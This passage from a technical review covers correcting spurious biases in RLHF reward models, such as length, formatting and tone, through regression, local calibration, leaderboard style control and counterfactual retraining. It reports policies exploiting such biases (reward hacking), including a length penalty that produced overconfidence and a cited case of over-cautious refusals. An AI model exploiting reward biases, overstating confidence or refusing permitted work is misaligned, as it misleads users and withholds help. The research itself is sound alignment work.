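On the audit data, this edit sets the reliance on attribute i to zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The general definition covers any edit that reduces the absolute value of gᵢ. Subtracting 0.8L therefore also counts, because it changes the coefficient of length from 0.5 to −0.3.

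The joint regression can separate only the attributes included in it. If nobody has measured formatting, it returns 0.8 for length, and the researcher could not tell from the result that an attribute was missing. Even a careful correction for a single attribute therefore requires measuring the others.

Once the researcher has both coefficients from a joint regression, subtracting the two terms in either order removes both biases from the example. The order does matter if the researcher fits and subtracts one straight line at a time. Correcting length first and then formatting leaves −0.3L + 0.18F, which still penalizes length. A second round reduces the remainder to about −0.11L + 0.06F, and further rounds bring it close to zero. Lamparth and colleagues warn that joint and sequential versions of more complicated corrections, such as a curve for one attribute and an edit to the network for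 another, can give different results, and they recommend reporting both.

### What the policy does with a corrected reward

How the policy responds depends on the correlation in its own responses. Lamparth and colleagues work out the case in which the reference policy's attributes follow a normal distribution and the reward is linear in them. With the KL penalty from earlier, the optimal policy shifts the average length by

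(coefficient of L + ρ × coefficient of F) / β

where ρ is the correlation between L and F in the reference policy's responses. The shift in formatting follows the same formula with L and F exchanged. The table applies this to the worked example with β = 1. Each cell gives the shift in length and then the shift in formatting, in standard deviations.

| Correction | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
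| None | +0.80, +0.80 | +0.50, +0.50 | +0.20, +0.20 |
| Subtract 0.8L | 0, +0.32 | −0.30, +0.50 | −0.60, +0.68 |
| Subtract 0.5L | +0.30, +0.50 | 0, +0.50 | −0.30, +0.50 |

When length and formatting have a correlation of 0.6, as in the audit data, correcting length also reduces formatting, because the reward for length had been increasing both. The cruder correction works best in this case. When the two attributes are uncorrelated, formatting rises by 0.50 with or without a length correction. When the correlation is −0.6, each bias had been limiting the other, so formatting rises by 0.50 or 0.68 after a length correction, depending on the correction used, instead of 0.20.

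Overlap therefore doesn't always make a single correction fail. With a length correction, the concern is attributes that become more common as responses get shorter. Endorsement of the user was one such attribute in the r/AITA data, and confidence is probably another, since hedges add words.

Best-of-N and GRPO compare only responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those responses. It can differ from the correlation across a whole dataset. For example, complicated questions get longer and more formatted answers than simple ones, so length and formatting are positively correlated across the dataset. But among answers to a single question, the correlation may be negative, because a list can shorten an answer.

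Lamparth and colleagues call a correction "reward bias substitution" when it shifts the policy along another spurious attribute without improving true quality. Their formal definition counts a shift in either direction, so a correction that also reduced formatting would qualify if quality did not improve. In practice, the cases that matter are those where the policy exploits the other bias more than before.

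Under GRPO, removing the length term can also increase the weight of the remaining terms, because it can reduce the spread of rewards within each group. If quality has a variance of 1 and the two attributes are uncorrelated within the group, the variance of the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and each remaining term gains about 10% in weight. The weights on quality and formatting rise by the same proportion, so this effect alone doesn't necessarily make the policy worse.

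### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length correction during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the Skywork Llama model that Fein and colleagues had tested for bias. The correction subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response. Lamparth and colleagues set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. Their correction has the same form as the single-attribute correction above, but they chose λ in advance instead of estimating it.

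To test factual accuracy, they asked each policy 1,000 open-ended TriviaQA questions and had it give an answer and a probability that the answer was right. A language model graded the answers. They used MMLU to check general ability. To test for sycophancy, they questioned the policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
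|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The fourth measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. With the strongest penalty, the changes were statistically significant in the first four measures but not in MMLU accuracy or sycophancy. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed about the same after training without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty, rather than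 RLHF in general, caused the damage.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from a fall in accuracy. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The evidence of harm is much weaker at λ = 4, which the researchers treat as an intermediate case.

Their explanation is that optimisation shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, since reward models tend to score confident answers higher and a length penalty discourages hedging. That seems plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. The reward model had the same preference at λ = 0, yet stated confidence did not rise. The penalty may have acted more directly, by lowering the reward for every hedge, check and recalled detail. Repeating the run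 with a reward model whose scores don't depend on hedging could test this. If confidence still rose, the reward model's bias would not be needed to explain it. Lamparth and colleagues instead propose regressing the reward on stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, holding length fixed.

The penalty may also be too large. At λ = 8, a response that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points, which may be far more than the reward model over-rewards those tokens. If so, the run is better evidence about heavy length penalties than about accurate corrections for length bias. A correction of the right size might do less harm.

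The null results on MMLU and sycophancy are also weaker evidence than they seem. An MMLU answer needs only a single letter, so a model that favors brevity has little to cut. The sycophancy test started from a policy that already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which the researchers say left little room for an increase. The test also didn't measure whether the policy endorses a user's conduct, as the short, sycophantic replies did in the r/AITA study, so it doesn't rule out that length penalties encourage such endorsement. The researchers didn't measure refusals to answer either, but they doubt that refusals explain the lost accuracy.

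An earlier experiment, described by Lamparth and colleagues, points in the same direction. Miao and colleagues applied a fixed length penalty to three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using a different reward model and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy's win rate still declined late in training, and they identified over-cautious refusals as the remaining problem. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because they gave examples but did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy. Still, over-cautious refusal is a different side effect from overconfidence, which suggests that tracking one extra attribute may not be enough.

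### Side effects on the other biases

A length correction can also reduce biases it does not target. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tests two length-only corrections on RewardBench. One subtracts a point for every 1,000 characters, and the other a length trend fitted by local regression. For each attribute, the paper separates pairs in which the better response has more of that attribute from pairs in which it has less.

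The table shows how much more accurate each reward model was, in percentage points, on pairs where the better response had more of the attribute than on pairs where it had less. A large positive gap suggests that the reward model favours the attribute, although the two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty. FsfairX is the reward model from the formatting tests above, and GRM is a smaller one with two billion parameters.

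| Reward model and attribute | No correction | Fixed length penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, length | +17.2 | +8.3 | +7.5 |
| FsfairX, exclamation marks | +19.7 | +14.2 | +13.1 |
| FsfairX, words shared with the prompt | −3.0 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| GRM, length | +0.6 | −2.9 | +2.3 |
| GRM, exclamation marks | +8.8 | +6.0 | +8.1 |
| GRM, words shared with the prompt | +2.3 | +3.3 | +0.4 |

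For FsfairX, both corrections roughly halved the gap for length and reduced the gap for exclamation marks by about 30%, as expected from the worked example when two favoured attributes are positively correlated. The gap for words shared with the prompt rose from slightly negative to slightly positive. This attribute is measured as a share of the response's words, so it tends to be higher in short responses, and a correction that favours short responses will tend to favour it too.

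GRM had almost no length gap to correct. The fixed penalty gave it one in the opposite direction, and local regression widened the existing one. As side effects, the fixed penalty reduced the gap for exclamation marks but increased the one for shared words. These changes are small, and the percentages for exclamation marks imply groups of only 141 and 97 pairs, so GRM's improvement there amounts to about three pairs. The paper's results for paragraphs and bold type are less useful here because the paragraph percentages with and without a length correction imply different numbers of pairs, and one bold-type group appears to contain very few.

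All of these figures measure how the corrections changed the reward models' choices within fixed pairs of responses. A policy trained on the corrected scores could still learn to produce combinations of attributes that are rare in RewardBench.

### When a single correction is enough

Correcting a single bias makes sense when the reward model has one large bias and only small others, because the policy then has little else to exploit. It can also work when the other favoured attributes rise and fall with the targeted one among responses to the same prompt, as long as their effects on the reward are roughly additive. This may be true of length and exclamation marks in FsfairX. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length-only edit inside the reward model improved the length-controlled win rate of best-of-N selection for four of five reward models.

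Correcting one bias is risky when the reward model also favours another attribute that becomes more common as the targeted one declines. For a length correction, confidence and agreement with the user are likely candidates, and overconfidence increased in the one training run where it was measured. A single correction is also risky when the reward model's preference for the attribute depends on formatting or the type of task, or when an edit to the network removes a direction that other attributes share. A smaller correction may limit the harm in these cases, but only a joint correction deals with the other biases.

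A developer can't tell from audit data alone which case applies. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for a broad class of benchmark scores, and the table of policy shifts illustrates why, since the same corrected reward leads to different behaviour depending on the correlation in the policy's own responses. The developer would need to sample from the policy after optimisation and measure length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy together. Joint corrections need the same check, because the policy can still exploit any attribute they don't cover.

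## Estimating the biases from scores and subtracting them

Correcting a reward model's scores takes fewer resources than changing the model itself. A developer scores many responses, estimates how much of each score comes from an attribute such as length, and subtracts that amount before selecting responses or training a policy. Estimating the right amount is the hard part, but the method needs no new human labels and very little computing. Huang and colleagues corrected about 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

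### The fixed length penalty

The simplest version subtracts the same amount for every character:

corrected score = r(x) − α × length

A common choice is α = 0.001, which subtracts one point for every 1,000 characters. No single α suits all reward models, because their scores have different scales. Suppose one model's length bias adds exactly 0.001 points per character, so that the penalty removes it entirely. A second model ranks responses in the same order, but its scores are ten times as large. Its bias adds 0.01 points per character, and the penalty removes only a tenth of that. A third model's scores are a tenth as large as the first's, so the penalty leaves it with a bias toward short answers nine times as strong as its original bias toward long ones.

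Huang and colleagues found that, across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the penalty reduced the average absolute rank correlation between score and length only from 0.293 to 0.209. It made some models score shorter answers higher and had no useful effect on Eurus-RM-7b.

The right α also depends on how much the responses differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, so the penalty changes their score difference by less than 0.6 points. In the AlpacaEval data, fewer than 40% of pairs are that close in length, so the same penalty affects the result more.

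### Fitting a curve to the scores

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed α with a curve that they estimate from the reward model's own scores. They use a standard method called LOWESS, a robust form of local regression:

1. Score a large set of responses and record the length of each.
2. For each response, find the responses closest to it in length. The researchers used the nearest third of the data when they had 150,000 responses or more, and the nearest 90% for RewardBench's 5,970.
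3. Fit a straight line of score against length to these neighbours, with weight (1 − (d/D)³)³ on each. Here d is the neighbour's difference in length and D is the largest such difference in the neighbourhood. A neighbour halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one 90% of the way gets 0.02.
4. Measure how far each score lies from the fitted value, and refit with less weight on the outliers. A score more than six times the median distance away gets no weight, so a few exceptionally good or bad responses cannot bend the curve. The researchers repeat this step three times.
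5. Subtract the fitted values from the scores.

For a pair of responses, the corrected difference is

r(x₁) − r(x₂) − (r̂(c(x₁)) − r̂(c(x₂)))

where r̂(c) is the height of the curve at attribute value c. The curve is in the reward model's own units, so the problem of scale disappears. It can also rise steeply among short answers and flatten among long ones, which a fixed penalty cannot do.

The method relies on three assumptions. Responses of different lengths must have the same true quality on average. The data must include enough responses near every length that matters. The bias must change smoothly with length, so that responses of similar length have similar biases.

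The last two assumptions are easy to satisfy for length. Huang and colleagues got stable improvements from a few hundred responses. The assumption about quality doesn't hold on RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter response is 60% accurate overall and 90% accurate in the Chat Hard section.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits the curve with a small model instead of local regression. It reports improvements with both best-of-N and DPO.

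### What length calibration achieved

On RewardBench, local regression raised the average score of the 33 reward models by 2.93 points. Applying the fixed penalty first increased the gain to 3.11 points. Depending on the variant, four or five models got worse, by about a point at most. The average absolute correlation with length fell from 0.293 to about 0.023. Reward models with a stronger length bias tended to gain more, and the correction reversed few of the choices made by models with little bias.

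The extra gain from the penalty is odd, because subtracting a straight line from the scores before fitting local straight lines lowers the fitted curve by exactly the same amount. The corrected scores are then the same as they would be without the penalty, so the difference between 2.93 and 3.11 must come from an implementation detail.

These results probably overstate the benefit. Huang and colleagues measured the correlation on the same responses they had fitted the curve to, so a value near zero mostly shows that the curve fitted well. The accuracy gain is more informative because the method never uses the labels, but RewardBench favours short answers. Accuracy peaked when they multiplied the correction by a constant γ of 1.4, subtracting 40% more than the estimated bias.

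Training a policy on the corrected scores gives better evidence. The researchers used FsfairX to label pairs of responses from Gemma 2 9B and trained Gemma on them with DPO. The policy's length-controlled win rate was 62.8% with the original scores, 67.5% with the fixed penalty and 69.5% with local regression, so the simpler fixed penalty achieved most of the improvement that local regression did. DPO on the uncorrected scores also lowered Gemma's average on eight other benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3, and both corrections reduced this loss.

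A later experiment with the same policy and reward model was less favourable. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports that local regression raised the length-controlled win rate from 55.3% to 60.6% but lowered the ordinary win rate from 58.6% to 51.3%. Some of that drop is expected because the judge in the ordinary comparison favours long answers. The policy's average on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, also fell from 8.07 to 7.96. With Llama 3 8B as the policy and the smaller GRM as the reward model, all three measures rose, two of them very slightly.

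### The trade-off on RM-Bench

The same paper applies both length corrections to RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in the easy split and the incorrect one in the hard split.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.43% | 75.74% | 49.82% | 71.33% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.39% | 77.11% | 59.55% | 73.02% |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.64% | 74.13% | 80.07% | 71.28% |
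| GRM, none | 86.68% | 71.47% | 45.68% | 67.95% |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.00% | 71.56% | 51.25% | 68.94% |
| GRM, local regression | 69.52% | 70.20% | 66.96% | 68.89% |

Some of the original accuracy on the easy split came from the bias, so a drop there isn't a fault in itself. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on the easy and hard splits. By this standard, local regression worked well on GRM, shrinking the gap between the splits from 41 points to less than 3. On FsfairX it overcorrected, turning a 39-point gap in favour of elaborate answers into a 20-point gap in favour of plain ones, while overall accuracy stayed the same.

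A developer who looked only at the hard split would see a 30-point improvement. The cruder fixed penalty did better on FsfairX overall, probably because it happened to be closer to the right size for these responses.

The corrections also affected attributes they did not target. When FsfairX labelled the training pairs, the preferred response had more bold type in 67% of the pairs whose responses differed in the amount of bold. Local regression on length alone reduced this to 61%. With GRM's labels, however, both length corrections slightly increased exclamation marks in Gemma's answers after DPO, from 0.50 per answer to 0.62 with local regression and 0.66 with the penalty.

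### Scores from different prompts

One possible reason for overcorrection is that the curve pools responses to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable. Arbitrary score differences between prompts may then appear as a length bias in the regression.

Suppose that essays average 3,000 characters and answers to short factual questions average 200. The essays score two points higher on average, but length has no effect on the score within either group. A line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of about 0.0007 points per character. Subtracting that line from the scores would make a 3,500-character essay lose about 0.36 points against an equally good essay of 3,000 characters.

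In a later re-test by Lamparth and colleagues, pooled calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across prompts but slightly increased the average correlation within them. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting addresses this problem. It requires several responses per prompt, which best-of-N and GRPO already produce.

Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to estimate the prompt's contribution directly. They argue that this contribution can become mixed up with format. If the training data always pairs requests for technical articles with technical articles, the reward model may learn to give high scores to anything that looks like one. In their example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical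 article on the subject higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

Their method adds a second linear layer, which reads the hidden representation at the last token of the prompt and predicts the average score of the responses. An extra term in the training loss penalises the squared difference between this prediction and each response's score. The researchers then subtract the prediction from each score. With this method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

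The extra loss term must have changed the order of the two scores by changing how the reward model learned to score responses. Subtracting the prediction cannot change the order, because the prediction depends only on the prompt and so shifts both scores by the same amount. The subtraction may still make training with PPO more stable, but it has no effect under GRPO, which already subtracts each group's average.

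Wang and colleagues also combine their method with a length correction. The reward model has one output for quality and another for length, and training discourages the quality output from correlating with length. In the combined version, they remove the prompt's contribution from both outputs before measuring the correlations. They train Llama 2 7B with PPO against each reward model and evaluate the policies on MT-Bench.

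| Correction | MT-Bench average |
|---|---|
| None | 3.09 |
| Length only | 3.12 |
| Prompt template only | 2.98 |
| Both, as separate methods | 3.21 |
| Both, in the combined version | 3.67 |

The combined version did better than either correction alone, which is encouraging for joint methods. But the reward models were weak. Even the uncorrected one was right on only 42% of Chat Hard pairs and 31% of Safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The template correction alone reduced accuracy on Chat pairs from 90% to 74%, but the combined version largely avoided this loss.

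### Correcting several attributes

To correct for two or more attributes, a developer can subtract one curve after another, fit the attributes together in an additive regression, fit a joint surface, or divide the responses into cells and use the average score in each.

Correcting the biases **one after another** is simple, but when the attributes are correlated, the result depends on the order. In the earlier worked example, correcting length first and then formatting leaves a bias of −0.3L + 0.18F, so a short formatted answer (L = −1, F = 1) scores 0.96 points higher than an equally good long plain one (L = 1, F = −1). The opposite order leaves 0.18L − 0.3F, and the long plain answer scores 0.96 points higher.

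Each further round of corrections multiplies the remaining error by the squared correlation, which is 0.36 here. Reducing the error at least tenfold takes three more rounds, but would take eleven if the correlation were 0.9.

The joint regression described earlier gives the same answer as repeating the corrections endlessly. It can fit a straight line or a curve to each attribute's effect, but it assumes that the effects add.

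Huang and colleagues tested a joint local surface in an appendix. They measured each response's length and counted its headers, lists and bold phrases together as Markdown features. They rescaled both measures to the same mean and standard deviation, then extended the local regression to two dimensions, using Euclidean distance to find each response's neighbours.

The joint correction raised the average RewardBench score by 2.58 points, compared with 1.86 for correcting Markdown alone and 2.93 for correcting length alone. Adding Markdown to the length correction therefore made the result slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the method does not deal with the correlation between the two attributes, and that Euclidean distance wrongly treats them as equally important.

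The second explanation is more convincing, because a regression on both attributes does account for their correlation. Another possibility is that much of the 1.86-point gain came from length, since longer answers tend to contain more Markdown. If so, the length correction left little formatting bias to correct, and the extra dimension mainly added noise. The single Markdown count is also crude, and would suit ArmoRM badly because bold type raises that model's scores a lot while lists barely affect them.

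If the better response in RewardBench often has more formatting, removing a formatting bias will reduce accuracy somewhat, so the small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the joint correction failed to remove the biases. Huang and colleagues did not use the joint correction in their DPO experiments, so its effect on a policy is unknown.

A developer could sort responses into bands by length, formatting and so on, then subtract from each response's score the average for its combination of bands. This makes no assumption about how the effects combine, but each added attribute leaves fewer responses per combination. With ten bands per attribute, RewardBench's 5,970 responses give an average of 597 per combination for one attribute, 60 for two, 6 for three and less than one for four.

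Correlation between the features makes this worse. If length and formatting follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, about 430 of the 5,970 responses are more than one standard deviation above average on both. Only about ten are more than one standard deviation above average in length and more than one below in formatting. The correction is therefore least reliable for unusual combinations, which a policy may learn to produce.

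A surface fitted by local regression has the same problem in a different form. To contain a third of evenly spread data, a neighbourhood must cover 33% of the attribute's range if there is one attribute, 58% of each attribute's range if there are two, and 80% if there are five. With five attributes, the regression is hardly local and can miss interactions it was meant to find.

### Style control in leaderboards

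The most widely used joint correction is in leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisation behind Chatbot Arena added style to its rankings. The regression predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models and the differences in style between their answers:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …)

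Each z is the difference between two answers in one attribute, divided by their total and then normalised. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The ranking uses only the strengths. Dubois and colleagues used this kind of regression for length in AlpacaEval, and this method extends it to four attributes at once.

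| Attributes in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Without length in the regression, lists have a coefficient of 0.111. With length included, this drops to 0.031, so more than 70% of the apparent preference for lists was due to answers with lists being longer. The coefficient for length hardly changes. This is the same confusion of correlated attributes as in the worked example, but in real votes. A correction for lists alone would have been more than three times as large as it should be.

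The choice of attributes also affects the ranking. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th with a correction for length alone, to 8th with one for Markdown alone, and to 10th with both. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th with either correction alone and to 18th with both.

Later versions include more attributes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds the number of emojis and the tone of the response, which a Gemini model sorts into five categories from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Loading time is easy to correct for because it is not part of the answer, but tone is harder. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the model to insult them as a joke. A single correction for tone would treat negativity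 as bias even when the user asked for it.

Style control cannot simply replace reward calibration. It estimates a language model's average strength, while a reward model has to score individual responses to new prompts. Because the regression fits a separate strength for each model, it does not require quality to be unrelated to style across the whole dataset. But when a model's longer answers win, the regression still cannot separate the effect of their length from the effect of their being more useful. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

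### When the effects do not add

An additive correction can leave a large bias even with unlimited data. Let the reward in the worked example also depend on the combination of length and formatting:

reward = quality + 0.5L + 0.5F + 0.4LF

If L and F follow a normal distribution, a joint linear regression finds the correct coefficient of 0.5 for each. Subtracting those terms leaves quality + 0.4LF. A very long, heavily formatted answer (L = F = 2) then still scores 0.4 × 2 × 2 = 1.6 points higher than an equally good answer of average length and formatting (L = F = 0).

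Checking the correlations in the audit data would again miss the problem. The bonus also grows faster as the policy moves further from the average. It is 0.4 points at L = F = 1, 1.6 at L = F = 2, and 3.6 at L = F = 3.

Fitting a separate curve for each attribute helps only on common combinations of attributes. The table shows the undeserved part of the score relative to an average answer when L and F have a correlation of 0.6.

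| Terms subtracted | Long and formatted (2, 2) | Short and plain (−2, −2) | Long and plain (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.6 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Two straight lines, fitted jointly | +1.6 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Two curves, fitted jointly | +0.2 | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Straight lines and the product LF | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The straight lines give very short, plain answers an undeserved bonus that they did not have before. The curves almost remove the error when length and formatting are both high or both low, but they nearly double the penalty on long, plain answers. Those answers, near (2, −2), are about 1,800 times rarer in the audit data than answers near (2, 2), so the large error on them has almost no effect on the fit.

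Including LF in the regression solves the problem in this example because the interaction has exactly that form. In practice, the developer has to guess which combinations matter, and five attributes already have ten pairwise products. A joint local surface could find the interaction without guessing, but only where there are enough nearby responses.

### When length is useful

Now suppose longer answers are somewhat better, with true quality rising by 0.2 points for each standard deviation of length. The regression finds a coefficient of 0.7 for length, 0.5 from bias and 0.2 from quality, and the correction subtracts all of it. If two answers have average formatting, one with L = 1 and the other with L = −1, the longer one should score 0.4 points higher, but their corrected scores are equal. More scores would not help, because scores alone cannot show how much of the 0.7 is bias.

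Huang and colleagues' constant γ allows a smaller correction. Setting γ to 0.71 would leave the right amount of credit for length, but using the same value for formatting would leave 0.14 points of bias per standard deviation. Each attribute therefore needs its own constant, which the developer has to choose using evidence other than the scores, such as human judgments of short and long answers that are equally correct. The right constants may also differ between tasks.

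The size of the correction can determine whether responses get shorter or longer during training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes experiments that use a critic, a network trained to predict how well a response will do, to supply the reward. This critic favoured short responses. The researchers fitted a length curve to its scores and trained four policies, subtracting a different amount of the curve for each. From the weakest correction to the strongest, response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6% during training.

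Subtracting the full curve should have removed the incentive to change length, but it produced answers a third longer. The fitted curve may not have matched the critic's bias on the responses the policy later wrote. These numbers come from a critic and may not hold for a reward model trained on human preferences, but the same problem could occur with any curve fitted before training.

### Multicalibration

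The problems with interactions and useful length both come from relying on scores alone. Multicalibration uses labels instead. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as multicalibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in many groups at once, including overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the term in 2018.

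For a reward model, one group might contain all pairs in which the first response is longer, another all pairs in which that response has less formatting, and a third the pairs in both groups. With narrow enough groups, multicalibration would remove the 0.4LF in the example and keep the deserved 0.2L, without assuming that effects add or that length is unrelated to quality. But like ordinary probability calibration, it would preserve any bias in the annotators' choices.

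No published work seems to apply multicalibration to style biases in reward models. A likely obstacle is the number of labels it needs. An observed preference rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points in a group of 100 comparisons and 16 points in a group of ten. Guy and colleagues warn that measurements of multicalibration can be mostly noise unless they account for this sampling error. Their measure gives less weight to noisier groups and reports the largest weighted error.

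They also describe a way to form the groups automatically, by picking an attribute at random, splitting the data at its median, keeping one half and repeating until the group reaches a minimum size, typically about ten. A developer could do the same with length, formatting and tone. The method would still need many labelled examples of rare combinations, such as long plain answers, which ordinary preference data seldom contain.

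## Retraining on examples that change chosen attributes

Ordinary preference data contains few long plain answers, but a developer can have a language model write them. Counterfactual data augmentation adds rewritten responses to the training data, with labels that teach the reward model not to reward the attribute that the rewrite added. This changes the reward model itself, so the developer doesn't need a formula for the bias. The developer still has to choose which attributes to rewrite and which response in each pair to label as better.

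### How added pairs change the training signal

In the sample of Skywork preference data described earlier, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one response was a list. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 such pairs, with the list chosen in 655. Adding 310 pairs in which the list is rejected lowers the share to half (655 of 1,310). A reward model whose only input was whether a response was a list would then score lists and prose equally. If 1,000 pairs were added instead, the share would fall to 33%, and the same model would score lists about 0.72 lower than prose. The number of added pairs therefore acts like the size of the correction in subtraction, and adding too many creates the opposite bias.

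Labelling the pair as a tie avoids this risk. The usual loss for a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and a lead of two points in either direction raises it to 1.127. More tied pairs pull the difference towards zero but never past it. Ties suit attributes that should make no difference. They are less suitable for added jargon, which people actively disliked.

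These counts are only a rough guide. If the two responses also differ in quality, the model may predict the label correctly from quality alone and learn little about the attribute.

### Constructing a pair

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an attribute and find responses that lack it.
2. Have a language model rewrite each response to add the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result to remove the attribute again, and use the two rewrites as the pair.
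4. Label the pair as a tie, or label the version without the attribute as better.
5. Mix the new pairs with ordinary preference data, so that the reward model doesn't learn from artificial examples alone.
6. Fine-tune the reward model on the mixture.

The third step comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it for measuring biases. Language models make changes beyond the one requested when they rewrite a response. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever the instruction. Suppose this tidying raises a response's score by 0.3 and jargon raises it by 0.2. Adding jargon to a plain response then raises the score by 0.5, which overstates the effect of jargon. Removing jargon from a technical response also raises the score, by 0.1, as if jargon lowered it. Comparing the first rewrite with the second gives the correct 0.2 in both cases,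 because both rewrites are tidy.

Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effects of everything else. The first condition is doubtful for length, since shortening a response may remove facts and lengthening it may introduce new ones.

### Joint retraining on length, jargon and vagueness

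Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting for their test pairs but a simpler method for training. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response showed the target bias, had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. The responses in each new pair therefore differ in quality as well as in the attribute, and only the rejected one has been rewritten. A reward model could learn to penalise signs of rewriting instead of the bias, but this is unlikely to explain the results below because both responses in each test pair were rewrites.

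For the joint experiment, the researchers pooled 500 examples each for length, jargon and vagueness. They fine-tuned the four reward models they had tested for bias, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The table shows how often the models preferred the version with more of the attribute.

| Attribute | Before | Trained on that attribute only | Trained on all three | People |
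|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% | 38.5% | roughly 15–20% |

Joint training brought jargon to within about two points of the human rate, but length remained 11.5 points above it. Vagueness probably remained about 20 points above the human rate, which is itself an estimate based on the average gap between models and people across all five attributes in the study. The average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

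Joint training did about as well as separate training on length and jargon, but less well on vagueness. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the separate runs used more examples per attribute (1,000, including 250 ordinary ones for jargon). The smaller improvement on vagueness could therefore come from having fewer examples or from interference between the corrections. It could also be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the separate runs extend about 13 to 15 points on either side of the estimated changes.

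Miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness. The drop for length is small given that the models chose the longer version 14.9 points less often. If every changed choice went from the longer version to the shorter one, about 9 changes per 100 pairs brought a model into agreement with people and about 6 did the opposite, a success rate of 62%. People did not choose the longer version in 66% of pairs, so switching choices at random would have worked about as well. The same calculation for jargon gives about 81%, against 79% for random switching.

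The models seem to have learned to penalise length and jargon in general, with little improvement in distinguishing when either is useful. The training data would encourage this, because the rewrites add the attribute only to losing responses. However, noise in the human labels makes improvements in this distinction harder to detect.

The three attributes were also the easier cases, which Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled because separate training had worked well on each. For lists and sycophancy, the reward models' rates had been at or slightly below the human rate, and separate training lowered them further. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, although both increases are within sampling error. The study's headline result, a fall in average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, covers the five separate corrections, not the joint one.

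The researchers report no results for lists or sycophancy after joint training and did not train a policy on the corrected scores. It is therefore unknown whether a policy would exploit the biases left out of joint training.

### Three contrasts and eight combinations

A response can be long or short, technical or plain, and vague or specific, which makes eight combinations. Changing one attribute at a time from a short, plain, specific response gives three contrasts, which cover only four of the eight. These contrasts don't train the reward model on responses that combine two or three of the changes, such as a response that is both long and technical.

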